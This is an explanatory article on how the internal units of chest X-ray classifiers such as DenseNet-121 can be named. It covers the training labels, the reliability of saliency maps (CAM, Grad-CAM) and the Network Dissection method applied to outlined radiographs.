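# Naming what the internal units of chest X-ray classifiers detect

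## What does a chest X-ray classifier compute between the image and the diagnosis?

A chest X-ray classifier is a program that takes a chest radiograph and returns a probability for each finding on a fixed list. A finding is something a radiologist can report from a radiograph, such as fluid around a lung or an enlarged heart. Many of these classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which turn the radiograph into hundreds of small intermediate images before they produce any probability. Each intermediate image is a *feature map*, a two-dimensional grid of numbers that one channel of one layer produces. The channel is a *unit* (papers also call it a kernel, filter or neuron). Each number in the grid is an *activation*, which is high where the unit responds to the image.

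Some researchers try to give units human-readable names based on what they respond to, such as consolidation or the border of the heart. Whether a unit can be named this way depends on how the network computes its probabilities and on its training labels.

### The findings

X-rays pass easily through air and poorly through fluid, soft tissue and bone. Healthy lung therefore looks dark on a film, while the heart, ribs and diaphragm look pale. Seven findings recur in the work on naming units.

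| Finding | What it is | How it looks on a frontal film |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | Fluid, pus or cells fill the air sacs of part of a lung | A solid white patch that hides the blood vessels behind it, sometimes with air-filled airways showing through as dark branches |
| Ground-glass opacity | Partial filling of the air sacs, or thickening of the tissue between them | A grey haze through which the vessels remain visible |
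| Infiltration | A loose, older word for abnormal material in the lung | Any ill-defined pale or patchy area |
| Atelectasis | Part of a lung has lost its air and shrunk | A pale band or wedge, often with neighbouring structures pulled towards it |
| Pleural effusion | Fluid between the lung and the chest wall | In an upright patient, whiteness at the base that fills the sharp corner between ribs and diaphragm |
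| Pneumothorax | Air between the lung and the chest wall | A dark zone without vessels, outside the thin white line of the lung's edge |
| Cardiomegaly | An enlarged heart | A heart shadow wider than about half the chest |

Some of these categories have clearer boundaries than others. Ground-glass opacity and consolidation differ mainly in density, and "infiltration" can cover both. For *Predicting COVID-19 Pneumonia Severity on Chest X-ray with Deep Learning* (2020), two chest radiologists and a radiology resident graded the opacity of each lung as 0 for none, 1 for ground-glass opacity, 2 for consolidation and 3 for white-out. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They agreed more about how much of each lung was involved, with a kappa of 0.71. If trained readers disagree this much about where ground-glass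 opacity ends and consolidation begins, a unit named "consolidation" cannot have a sharper boundary than theirs.

### From one film to 1,024 feature maps

This section follows DenseNet-121. Huang, Liu and colleagues designed the DenseNet family to recognise objects in everyday pictures (*Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*, 2016). Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues trained the 121-layer version on chest films, first to detect pneumonia alone and then to detect 14 findings (*CheXNet*, 2017). DenseNet-121 became a standard choice, and Khakzar, Musatian and colleagues used it for every model whose units they named (*Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models*, 2021).

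The network's basic operation is the convolution. It places a small window of weights, usually 3 by 3, over one spot on the incoming grids, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and writes the sum of the products into the matching cell of a new grid. The window then moves to the next spot. Because the weights stay the same at every position, a unit that responds to a texture at the base of the left lung will respond to the same texture at the top of the right one. Between convolutions, a step called ReLU replaces every negative number with zero.

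DenseNet groups these layers into "dense blocks". Each layer in a block receives the maps of all the layers before it in that block and adds 32 new ones. Between blocks, a "transition layer" combines the maps into half as many, then averages every 2-by-2 square into one cell, which halves the grid in each direction. The grid sizes below come from Huang and colleagues and are for a film of 224 by 224 pixels, the size CheXNet uses. The numbers of maps are calculated from their rules.

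| Stage | Grid | Feature maps afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution (7-by-7 window) | 112 × 112 | 64 |
| Pooling | 56 × 56 | 64 |
| Dense block 1, 6 layers | 56 × 56 | 64 + 6 × 32 = 256 |
| Transition | 28 × 28 | 128 |
| Dense block 2, 12 layers | 28 × 28 | 128 + 12 × 32 = 512 |
| Transition | 14 × 14 | 256 |
| Dense block 3, 24 layers | 14 × 14 | 256 + 24 × 32 = 1,024 |
| Transition | 7 × 7 | 512 |
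| Dense block 4, 16 layers | 7 × 7 | 512 + 16 × 32 = 1,024 |

By this point, the network has turned the film into 1,024 maps of 7 by 7. Together they contain 50,176 numbers, exactly as many as the film had pixels, but they keep very little detail about where something is and a great deal about which of 1,024 patterns is present.

The coarseness matters when laying a feature map over the film. Each cell of a final map corresponds to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, a seventh of the film's width and height, and a small nodule fills only a fraction of that patch. The cell's activation also depends on a much wider area, since every convolution combines values from neighbouring cells. Larger inputs give finer maps. In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) used films of 320 by 320 pixels, so the final maps of their DenseNet-121 were 10 by 10.

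### From 1,024 feature maps to a probability

What remains is short enough to write out in full. *Global average pooling* replaces each final map by the mean of its 49 activations. For each finding, the network then multiplies each of the 1,024 means by a weight, adds the products, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function. Write $f_k(i,j)$ for the activation of unit $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $w_{c,k}$ for the weight from unit $k$ to finding $c$. The probability of finding $c$ is then

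$$p_c = \sigma\Big(b_c + \sum_{k=1}^{1024} w_{c,k}\,\bar f_k\Big), \qquad \bar f_k = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\sum_{j=1}^{7} f_k(i,j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $b_c$ is a constant that training sets for each finding. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a total of 2 gives about 0.88, and a total of −2 gives about 0.12. Each finding has its own sigmoid, so the 14 probabilities need not add up to one: a patient can have an effusion and an enlarged heart at once.

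The classifier scores all 14 findings from the same 1,024 means. Each unit has 14 weights, one per finding, and any of them may be positive, negative or close to zero, so no unit is tied by construction to a single finding such as consolidation or effusion. Averaging also discards how a unit's activation is spread across the image. A unit with an activation of 4.9 in one cell and zero elsewhere has a mean of 0.1, and so does a unit with an activation of 0.1 in every cell. A small dense patch and a haze over the whole chest can therefore produce the same mean.

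Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, compared averaging with alternatives on another convolutional network, ResNet-50. Taking the maximum of each map instead of the mean gave about the same accuracy. They got the best accuracy from a formula adjustable between the mean and the maximum, when they set it fairly close to the maximum.

The quality of the resulting probabilities varies a lot by finding. Rajpurkar and colleagues measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a random film with the finding above a random film without it. The AUC was 0.92 for cardiomegaly and 0.89 for pneumothorax. Infiltration had the lowest of the 14 findings, at 0.73, perhaps because the term is so vague.

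Convolutional networks are no longer the newest design in the field. The main alternative is the vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. In *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues (2026) write that transformers generally need more pre-training, because they have fewer built-in assumptions about images, but can outperform convolutional networks when there is enough data. The most recent systems in their review join an image encoder to a large language model and draft whole reports. They still treat CheXNet as a landmark and describe convolutional networks as widely used for chest films. A study of convolutional units therefore covers an established family of models, but its results may not hold for the newest ones.

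### Where the training labels come from

Such a network needs tens of thousands of labelled X-rays or more, and no hospital can spare radiologists to label them by hand. The labels usually come from software that searches radiologists' existing reports for findings.

Wang and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) labelled ChestX-ray8, a set of 108,948 frontal films from 32,717 patients, using software that searched the radiology reports for eight findings and discarded negated or uncertain mentions. The NIH later extended the set to 14 labels and 112,120 films under the name ChestX-ray14, and CheXNet was trained on this version. When Wang and colleagues checked their method against reports coded by human annotators, 90% of the labels it assigned were correct overall, but only 74% were correct for infiltration and 66% for pneumonia.

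CheXpert, from Stanford Hospital, is about twice as large, with 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients. Irvin and colleagues wrote a new rule-based labeller for 14 observations: 12 abnormalities, plus "support devices" and "no finding". It marks each observation as positive, negative or uncertain. The uncertain label matters because it can be more common than the positive one. For consolidation, 12.8% of the training studies are uncertain and 6.8% are positive.

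MIMIC-CXR, from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, is larger still. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes a version with 377,110 images from 227,827 studies, labeled for the CheXpert categories by two text-mining tools. One of its sample reports shows what the labels leave out. The radiologist described opacities at both lung bases, "larger on the left side", possibly due to atelectasis, and added, "If any, there is a small right pleural effusion." The labels for this film are uncertain atelectasis, uncertain pneumonia, uncertain edema, airspace opacity and pleural effusion. They omit the side and size of the findings, and they mark the effusion as positive even though the radiologist was unsure there was one.

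Unlike the other three datasets, BrixIA labels films with severity scores, so a network trained on it estimates severity and gives no probabilities for named findings. Radiologists at the Spedali Civili hospital in Brescia, Italy, began routinely scoring the films of COVID-19 patients during the first wave of the pandemic. According to *Upskilling or deskilling?*, two horizontal lines, one at the lower edge of the aortic arch and one at the lower edge of a large pulmonary vein, divide each lung into an upper, a middle and a lower zone, and the radiologist scores each of the six zones from 0 to 3. A 0 means no abnormality, a 1 means changes in the tissue between the air sacs, a 2 means the air sacs are also affected but less than the tissue around them, and a 3 means changes in the air sacs dominate. The total runs from 0 to 18. *Vision Transformer-based Model for Severity Quantification of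 Lung Pneumonia Using Chest X-ray* (2023) reports that the dataset has 4,695 films, far fewer than the other three. Khakzar and colleagues trained some of their models on the total score and others on the six zone scores.

### Why no unit has to mean anything

Training compares the network's probabilities with the labels and adjusts all its weights, in every layer, to reduce a penalty. For the 14-finding version of CheXNet the penalty on one film is

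$$L = -\sum_{c=1}^{14}\big[\,y_c \log p_c + (1-y_c)\log(1-p_c)\,\big]$$

where $y_c$ is 1 if the label for finding $c$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The formula contains the 14 probabilities and the 14 labels, and nothing else about the film. There is no term for where the consolidation lies, none for what consolidation looks like, and none for what any individual unit responds to. Wang and colleagues did have a radiologist draw boxes around 1,600 instances of findings, but these cover only 983 of their films, under 1% of the set, and they kept them for testing. BrixIA's zone scores give a rough location, though no finding by name.

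A unit that responds to the chest drain of a patient with a pneumothorax can therefore lower the penalty just as well as one that responds to the pneumothorax. Even a network that has learned the right patterns can spread them over its units in a way that makes the units hard to name. Suppose that $a$ measures how much consolidation a film shows, and $e$ how much effusion. In one network, unit 1 outputs $a$ and unit 2 outputs $e$, so both are easy to name. In another, unit 1 outputs $a+e$ and unit 2 outputs $a+2e$. The second network recovers consolidation with the weights 2 and −1, since $2(a+e)-(a+2e)=a$, and effusion with the weights −1 and 1. Both networks give the same probabilities for every film and incur the same penalty, so the labels provide no basis for choosing between them. But each unit in the second network responds to both findings, so neither has a name a radiologist would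 accept.

Khakzar and colleagues also caution that training their CheXpert models on labels for certain pathologies does not imply that individual units detect features of those pathologies. Such training does not rule it out either. The ReLU acts on each channel separately, not on arbitrary mixtures of channels, which is one reason to try to name individual units.

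## What does a saliency map show, and what does it leave out?

Most explanations of a chest X-ray classifier highlight regions of the film rather than describe the classifier's internal units. A saliency map, also called input feature attribution, is a heat map of how much each region of the image contributed to a prediction. Software can compute one for any trained network without extra labels. The simplest kind is computed directly from the feature maps and weights of the network's last section, so its formula shows exactly what information it uses and what it loses.

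### Class activation mapping

Rajpurkar and colleagues used class activation mapping (CAM) to show which parts of a film mattered to CheXNet. The method multiplies each of the 1,024 final feature maps by its weight for the finding, then adds the results cell by cell:

$$M_c(i,j) = \sum_{k=1}^{1024} w_{c,k}\, f_k(i,j)$$

This gives one 7-by-7 map for finding $c$. They enlarged the map to the size of the film and laid it on top. In one of their examples, a patient has a large effusion on the right, and the map highlights the right lower chest. In another, a patient with lung cancer has two large masses, and the map highlights both.

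The formula is almost the same as the one for the probability. To get the probability, the network averages each feature map over its 49 cells and then takes the weighted sum. Taking the weighted sum in every cell first and averaging afterwards gives the same total:

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_{k=1}^{1024} w_{c,k}\,\bar f_k = b_c + \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j)$$

Here $z_c$ is the total that goes into the sigmoid. A cell with a map value of 2 adds 2/49, or about 0.04, to that total, and a cell with a value of −2 subtracts the same amount. The map therefore accounts for the whole score apart from the constant $b_c$. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) conclude in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that the map is a rearrangement of the score and not an independent check on it. When the network is wrong about a film, the map shows the same evidence that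 led to the error.

### Grad-CAM and input gradients

CAM works only on networks that end in averaging and one layer of weights. Grad-CAM works on a wider range of networks because it computes its weights from gradients instead. The gradient of the score $z_c$ with respect to an activation is how fast the score changes as that activation changes. Grad-CAM averages this gradient over all the cells of a unit's feature map and uses the average as the unit's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero.

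On a network like CheXNet, the gradient for unit $k$ is $w_{c,k}/49$ in every cell, so Grad-CAM gives the CAM map divided by 49, with negative values set to zero. Chapagai and colleagues checked this on eight films, and the two calculations agreed to within rounding error. Because the negative values are removed, a reader can't distinguish a cell with strong evidence against the finding from a cell with no evidence.

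Input gradients go all the way back to the pixels. Cohen, Bertin and Frappier (2019), in *Chester*, built a free chest X-ray tool that runs in a web browser, and for each pixel it shows

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial I(x,y)}\right)$$

where $I(x,y)$ is the brightness of the pixel. The result has the full resolution of the input, while CAM enlarges 49 cells. But it measures sensitivity, which is not quite the same as contribution. Cohen and colleagues note that the gradient is high on a nodule and also next to it, because the surrounding pixels affect how strongly the network responds to the nodule.

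### What the sum hides

In each cell, CAM reduces 1,024 products to one number. Suppose two units both have a weight of 0.5 for edema (fluid in the lung tissue, often caused by a failing heart). One responds to the heart border and the other to opacity at the base of the lung. Suppose also that every other unit outputs zero in a cell low on the left side of the chest, where the heart meets the lung base.

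| | Heart-border unit | Basal-opacity unit | Map value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film A | 3 | 1 | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 |
| Film B | 1 | 3 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 |

The cell has the same heat on both films and adds 0.04 to the score on each. Most of that 0.04 comes from the outline of the heart on film A and from whiteness in the lung on film B. A radiologist checking the prediction would look for different things on the two films, but the map doesn't show what to look for on each.

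Computing the maps for the other findings doesn't help much, because all 14 together give 14 numbers per cell, and a reader would have to recover 1,024 activations from them. A cell can also be cold when units are active there. If the basal-opacity unit had a weight of −0.5 and both units had an activation of 4, the products would cancel and the map value would be zero.

One of the two small networks from the end of the last section had a unit for consolidation, $a$, and a unit for effusion, $e$. The other had the mixtures $a+e$ and $a+2e$. If those relations hold in every cell, the second network's consolidation map is $2(a+e)-(a+2e)=a$, the same as the first's. The two networks produce identical saliency maps for every film, although only the first has units a radiologist could name.

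Input gradients leave out the same information. A pixel affects the score through many units at once, and its gradient is the sum over all of those paths.

Chest X-rays often show several findings in one place. In the MIMIC-CXR report quoted in the last section, the base of the right lung may contain collapsed lung, pneumonia and a small effusion. A hot region there on a pneumonia map is equally consistent with a network that detected pneumonia and one that detected the fluid and learned that fluid and pneumonia tend to occur together. One of Rajpurkar and colleagues' examples is a patient with a right-sided pneumothorax and a chest drain. The radiologist who wrote the caption says the model detected the abnormal lung. It may have, but wherever the drain crosses the hot region, the map can't show whether the model responded to the lung or the drain.

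### How often the heat lands on the finding

The argument so far has assumed that the map is accurate. Critics also say that saliency maps often highlight the wrong part of the image.

The main benchmark for chest X-ray saliency maps is CheXlocalize, a set of Stanford X-rays on which two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, including support devices such as drains and pacemakers. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings again to measure how well human experts do. The benchmark tested seven saliency methods on convolutional networks and scored them in two ways. The *hit rate* is the share of cases in which the highest-scoring point on the map lies inside the reference outline. *Intersection over union* (IoU) is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover, so it is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

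Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best of the seven, but averaged over the ten findings, its hit rate was 29% below the radiologists' and its IoU was 24% below. The gap was largest for small findings and those with complicated shapes. On IoU, though, Grad-CAM beat the radiologists for atelectasis and consolidation.

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight saliency methods for localisation, dependence on the trained weights, and repeatability. They used classifiers trained on 8,646 films for pneumothorax and 12,039 for pneumonia. To measure localisation, they treated each pixel of the map as a yes-or-no guess and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the highlighted area covers the finding without spilling over. They also scored a crude baseline,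 the average of all the outlines in the training and validation films, which is the same for every patient.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average outline, same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained on outlines or boxes | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which builds its map from whole regions instead of single pixels, beat the average outline on both datasets. Grad-CAM did no better than the average outline on either dataset.

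In the second test, Arun and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until none of the trained weights remained. A map that reflects what the network learned should then look very different. They counted a method as passing if its original and final maps were no more alike than maps of two different films. Five of the eight methods failed for pneumothorax and two for pneumonia. XRAI, the best at localisation, failed for both, which suggests that its maps depend more on the film than on the network. Grad-CAM passed for both.

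To test repeatability, Arun and colleagues trained the same architecture twice and compared the maps on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. For pneumothorax, the saliency methods scored between 0.18 and 0.64, while the outputs of two networks trained to outline the pneumothorax scored 0.98. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* reports that on CheXpert, the overlap between the highlighted areas and the experts' regions varied substantially across five training runs that differed only in their random starting weights. Not all of this variation counts against the maps, because two networks can reach similar accuracy from different evidence, and faithful maps of them would then differ too. Arun and colleagues themselves say that interpretations need not agree across models.

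Saliency maps in newer work still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. Chapagai and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on the NIH films and tested it on 520 outlined findings from CheXlocalize. The Grad-CAM peak fell inside the outline for 57.5% of them, against 88.8% for the radiologists' chosen points. The figure for a vision transformer was 38.1%. The DenseNet's hit rate also depended heavily on the finding. It was 96% for cardiomegaly on the NIH films, where the target is a large box around the heart, and 5% for pleural thickening on films from two hospitals in Hanoi. The study's Grad-CAM maps passed the randomisation test, as Grad-CAM had in 2020.

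### When the location is right

A low hit rate may mean that the map misrepresents the network, or that it faithfully shows a network that relied on something other than the finding. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) distinguishes localisation accuracy from *faithfulness*, which is how well an explanation reflects the basis of the decision. Researchers usually test faithfulness by altering the highlighted parts of the image and measuring how the prediction changes.

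*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an imaginary dataset in which every film with a fracture carries the side marker "R" and every film without one carries "L". A network learns to read the marker and ignores the bones. One saliency method highlights the marker, and another highlights bones at random. The second method gets a better hit rate because it sometimes lands on a fracture, although the first shows what the network did.

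Their own design, MedicalPatchNet, avoids the problem by cutting a film into 64 square patches, scoring each patch separately and averaging the scores. No information passes between patches before the averaging, so each patch affects the answer only through its own score, and a map of the scores shows exactly what each patch contributed. An ordinary CAM map is less exact because each cell of its 7-by-7 grid also depends on pixels well outside the square it covers on the film.

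The restriction lowered the mean AUC over the ten CheXlocalize findings only slightly, to 0.907 from 0.908 for an ordinary network with the same backbone. The hit rate was 0.485, compared with 0.376 for Grad-CAM on the ordinary network and 0.814 for radiologists. The map is right by construction about which patches counted, so I wouldn't attribute the remaining gap with radiologists to errors in the map. Some of the gap comes from a difference in task. A radiologist asked to mark an enlarged heart outlines the whole heart, while a network may need only its edge.

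MedicalPatchNet therefore comes close to resolving the complaint about inaccurate maps, at least down to squares of 64 by 64 pixels. It does not address the other complaint, so the maps for films A and B would still look alike. Wienholt and colleagues write that their maps show where the evidence for a finding arises but not which visual concept inside the patch is responsible, and that the features inside each patch classifier remain a black box.

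### What saliency maps are good for

Saliency maps have advantages over named units. Nobody has to decide in advance which concepts to look for or pay radiologists to outline them, and a DenseNet-121 yields the CAM maps for all 14 findings in a single pass. Gradients can also measure the contribution of internal units instead of pixels, so the same mathematics can be used to study the units.

Location alone can also be enough to reveal a problem. If a pneumonia map is hottest over a side marker in the corner of the film, something is wrong, whatever the units there respond to. Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, found maps that highlighted a chest drain instead of the pneumothorax, and took this as a sign that their models were biased towards drains. Wienholt and colleagues show a film with a drain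 but no pneumothorax, which their networks wrongly classified as pneumothorax. All four saliency methods they compared highlight the drain, and because the film has no pneumothorax to highlight, the location is enough to reveal the shortcut.

It is less clear that the maps help a radiologist diagnose a particular patient. Wollek and colleagues had three readers judge 160 films for pneumothorax, first with the model's prediction and then with a saliency map added. Grad-CAM maps improved neither sensitivity nor specificity. Maps built from a transformer's attention raised sensitivity from 61% to 64%, or three more correct readings out of 135. Afterwards the readers said the maps had helped them understand the model's strengths and weaknesses, including its attention to drains. With only three readers, the study is weak evidence either way.

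To measure whether the heat is in the lungs, *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network* (2025) keeps the hottest 20% of each Grad-CAM map and calculates how much of that heat falls inside a rough lung region. This method doesn't require outlines of the disease, but it would give a perfect score to a map whose heat falls on a drain crossing the lung.

Chapagai and colleagues tested a similar measure on a large scale. They divided the share of the heat inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest takes up, and checked whether the result separates correct positive predictions from false ones. On the NIH films, this measure had an AUC of 0.48 for the DenseNet, no better than chance, while the model's own confidence reached 0.65. On the films from Hanoi, the heat measure reached 0.62 and confidence 0.69. Adding the heat measure to a confidence-based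 error detector set up on NIH films gave no useful improvement at any hospital, and it made the DenseNet's detector worse on the Hanoi films.

Their explanation is that a confident false positive also comes from strong evidence, which usually lies in the chest, as it does for a true positive. Identifying that evidence requires examining the products $w_{c,k}\,f_k(i,j)$ before the network adds them up, and knowing what each unit $k$ responds to.

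## How can a unit be named by comparing it with outlined findings?

A unit can be named by running the network on images in which people have already outlined things, and checking which outlines the unit's strongest activations fall inside. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a procedure that needs no human judgement once the outlines exist. It scores how well each unit's strongest activations match the outlines of trees, then of dogs, and so on through a long list of concepts. A concept is any category with a plain name, such as a finding, a body part, a device or a texture. The unit takes the name of the concept it scores best on, provided the score is high enough. Bau and colleagues used everyday photographs, and Khakzar and colleagues later applied the procedure to chest films.

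### The procedure

Network Dissection needs a trained network and an *annotation set*, which is a collection of images with outlined concepts. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. For each unit $k$, the steps are:

1. Run every image in the annotation set through the network and store the unit's feature map for each one.
2. Pool the activations from all positions in all of those maps, and find the threshold $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% exceed, so that $P(f_k > T_k) = 0.005$.
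3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of its image. Bilinear interpolation fills in the pixels between cell centres with a weighted average of the four nearest cells.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$. The marked pixels on image $n$ form the mask $M_k(n)$.
5. For each concept $c$, compare the masks with the outlined areas $L_c(n)$ by intersection over union, adding up pixels over the images before dividing:

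$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_n |M_k(n) \cap L_c(n)|}{\sum_n |M_k(n) \cup L_c(n)|}$$

6. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU is above 0.04. The unit then counts as a *concept detector*.

Each unit gets its own threshold because activation scales differ between units. An activation of 3 may be routine for one unit and rare for another. The 0.5% applies to the annotation set as a whole, so a unit can mark a third of one film and nothing on the next fifty. This is expected of a unit that detects something rare.

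The formula divides the total intersection across all images by the total union, so films with large outlines dominate the result. Suppose a unit marks half of a small opacity on one film, with an intersection of 1 and a union of 2, and misses a large opacity on another, with an intersection of 0 and a union of 18. The formula gives 1/20, or 0.05, whereas the average of the two films' scores is 0.25.

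The two studies also sum over different sets of images. Bau and colleagues include every image that has a labelled concept in the same category as $c$. When they score a unit on "dog", a mark on a photograph of a horse enlarges the union and lowers the score. Khakzar and colleagues include only the images that contain $c$, so marks on other films are not counted.

### One unit worked through

Take an invented annotation set of 200 chest films and a unit in the last layer of a DenseNet-121, which has 49 cells per film. That makes 9,800 activations, of which 49 exceed the threshold. To keep the counting simple, skip the interpolation and measure areas in cells. Forty of the films have outlined consolidation, with six cells outlined on each, or 240 cells in total. The 49 marked cells are distributed as follows:

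| Where the marked cell lies | Cells |
|---|---|
| Inside an outlined consolidation | 11 |
| Elsewhere on a film with consolidation | 4 |
| On a film without consolidation | 34 |

Under Khakzar and colleagues' rule, the intersection is 11 and the union is 240 + 4 = 244. The IoU is 11/244, or 0.045, so the unit is named a consolidation detector. If the other 160 films all have some other finding outlined, Bau and colleagues' rule adds the 34 remaining cells to the union. The IoU is then 11/278, just under 0.040, so the unit is not named a consolidation detector.

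The 34 cells could be the most informative part of the table, since they may show that the unit responds to any whiteness at the base of the lung, including effusions. Leaving them out also makes it easier to mistake an anatomical unit for a pathological one. A unit that responds to every heart, healthy or enlarged, will overlap with the boxes on films with cardiomegaly, and its responses to normal hearts will count against it only indirectly, because each cell marked on a normal film uses up part of the 0.5%.

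The unit's score of 0.045 is low mostly because it can mark only 49 cells, while radiologists outlined 240. On the films with consolidation, 11 of the 15 cells it marked are inside the outlines.

Interpolation changes the size of the marked area, so the masks do not cover exactly 0.5% of the pixels. If a single cell has an activation of 3, its neighbours have 0 and the threshold is 2, the marked area shrinks to about a quarter of a cell. With an activation of 10 and the same threshold, it grows to nearly two cells. CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, a faster version of the original code, gives slightly different results because it enlarges the maps with a different interpolation function.

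### What the method found in scene classifiers

Bau and colleagues assembled an annotation set called Broden from five existing collections of labelled photographs, keeping only labels that had at least ten images. Broden has 1,197 concepts in six categories: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. People had outlined most of the concepts pixel by pixel, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images, and software assigned the colours.

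Bau and colleagues then named units in several convolutional networks. Some had learned to recognise objects from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million images, and others had learned to recognise scenes, such as kitchens and coasts, from a collection called Places. The scene networks had more distinct detectors, including many for objects, although their training labels were only for scenes. This matters for chest films because it shows that a unit can match a concept that is not among the training labels. They suggest that a network learns to detect objects because scenes consist of them.

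The project page of Bau and colleagues lists the two best units for each of five objects in three networks trained on scenes. The IoU of the better unit was:

| Network | House | Dog | Train | Plant | Airplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0.142 | 0.216 | 0.293 | 0.126 | 0.172 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.137 | 0.203 | 0.145 | 0.139 | 0.164 |
| VGG-16 | 0.070 | 0.205 | 0.126 | 0.086 | 0.150 |

Most names rest on weaker matches than these. MIT CSAIL's *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists results for one layer of 256 units. Six units are named "grass", with IoUs from 0.04 to 0.13, and five are named "tree", with IoUs of 0.05 or 0.06. About 60% of the layer's units match no concept well enough to get a name.

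The kind of concept a unit detects depends on its layer, with mostly colours and textures near the input and more objects and parts near the output. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) extended the study to a DenseNet. Its last convolutional layer had more distinct detectors than those of VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, but fewer than that of ResNet.

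Training also affected which detectors a network had. Networks that learned from images without human labels had many texture detectors and few object detectors. One that had learned to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour. Bau and colleagues also compared versions of one scene network, AlexNet, with different training settings. Three runs from different random starting weights had similar numbers of detectors. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, reduced the number significantly, while accuracy rose slightly from 50.0% to 50.5%. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many units can be named. Random mixtures of a layer's units also matched far fewer concepts than the units themselves, which supports examining units one at a time.

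Bau and colleagues hired raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk to test whether people would accept the names. The raters saw 15 images per unit, with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of them. The test covered only units for which people had already agreed on a description, including 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer. In that layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the descriptions people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Zhou and colleagues break down the 71% by type of name, reporting that raters accepted 75% of object names but only 39% of texture names. Some disagreements were about how to describe the same pattern. For example, the procedure named one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

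That example is discouraging for radiology because ground-glass opacity is essentially a texture, and a unit that detects horizontal lines could easily be named after ribs or tubing. Even in the layer with the best names, raters rejected more than a quarter of them, and the test left out the 62 units that people found hardest to describe.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) argues that the best units Bau and colleagues display reach an IoU of only about 0.3, that the threshold of 0.04 is low and not justified, and that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. It adds that the overlap doesn't show whether the network uses the unit for that concept. Bau and colleagues had already reported that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. This supports comparisons between networks, but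 it doesn't show whether a particular unit with an IoU of 0.045 deserves its name.

### Outlined chest films

Broden is of no use for radiographs, so Khakzar and colleagues took their outlines from two other sets. The first is Wang and colleagues' set of 1,600 boxes on 983 NIH films, which mark eight findings: atelectasis, cardiomegaly, effusion, infiltration, mass, nodule, pneumonia and pneumothorax.

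The second set is General Blockchain's *COVID-19 Chest X-ray Segmentations Dataset*. Radiologists working with this image-annotation company outlined 100 films from a public collection of COVID-19 and other pneumonia cases, pixel by pixel instead of with boxes. The set defines 14 concepts:

| Group | Concepts, with the number of films on which each has an outline |
|---|---|
| Anatomy | Right lung (100), cardiomediastinum (100), left lung (99), airways (99) |
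| Findings | Ground-glass opacity (93), consolidation (32), pleural effusion (2), pneumothorax (1) |
| Devices | Monitoring probes (26), tubings (16), endotracheal tube (13), central venous line (11), nasogastric tube (10), chest tube (0) |

The cardiomediastinum is the heart, the large vessels and the other structures between the lungs. An endotracheal tube carries air into the windpipe, and a nasogastric tube runs through the nose to the stomach.

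Consolidation is not among the eight NIH findings, so any unit named "consolidation" is named using only 32 films. Only 11 of the 14 concepts in the COVID-19 set would meet Bau and colleagues' minimum of ten images. Chest tubes have no outlines, although they are one of the cues that mislead pneumothorax classifiers.

A concept with a single outlined film is almost certain to produce false names. Suppose the one pneumothorax outline fills four cells of a 7-by-7 map, and each unit's marked cells are scattered at random. If a unit has a 0.5% chance of marking any given cell, it has about a 2% chance of marking at least one of the four. Marking one of the four gives an IoU of 0.25, far above the threshold of 0.04, so about 20 of 1,024 units would match pneumothorax by chance. Real activations cluster on particular films, so the number would differ, but the threshold would still not rule out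 chance matches. The NIH boxes add more examples of pneumothorax and effusion if the two sets' labels are merged, but Khakzar and colleagues don't describe how they handle findings that occur in both.

### What the procedure can miss

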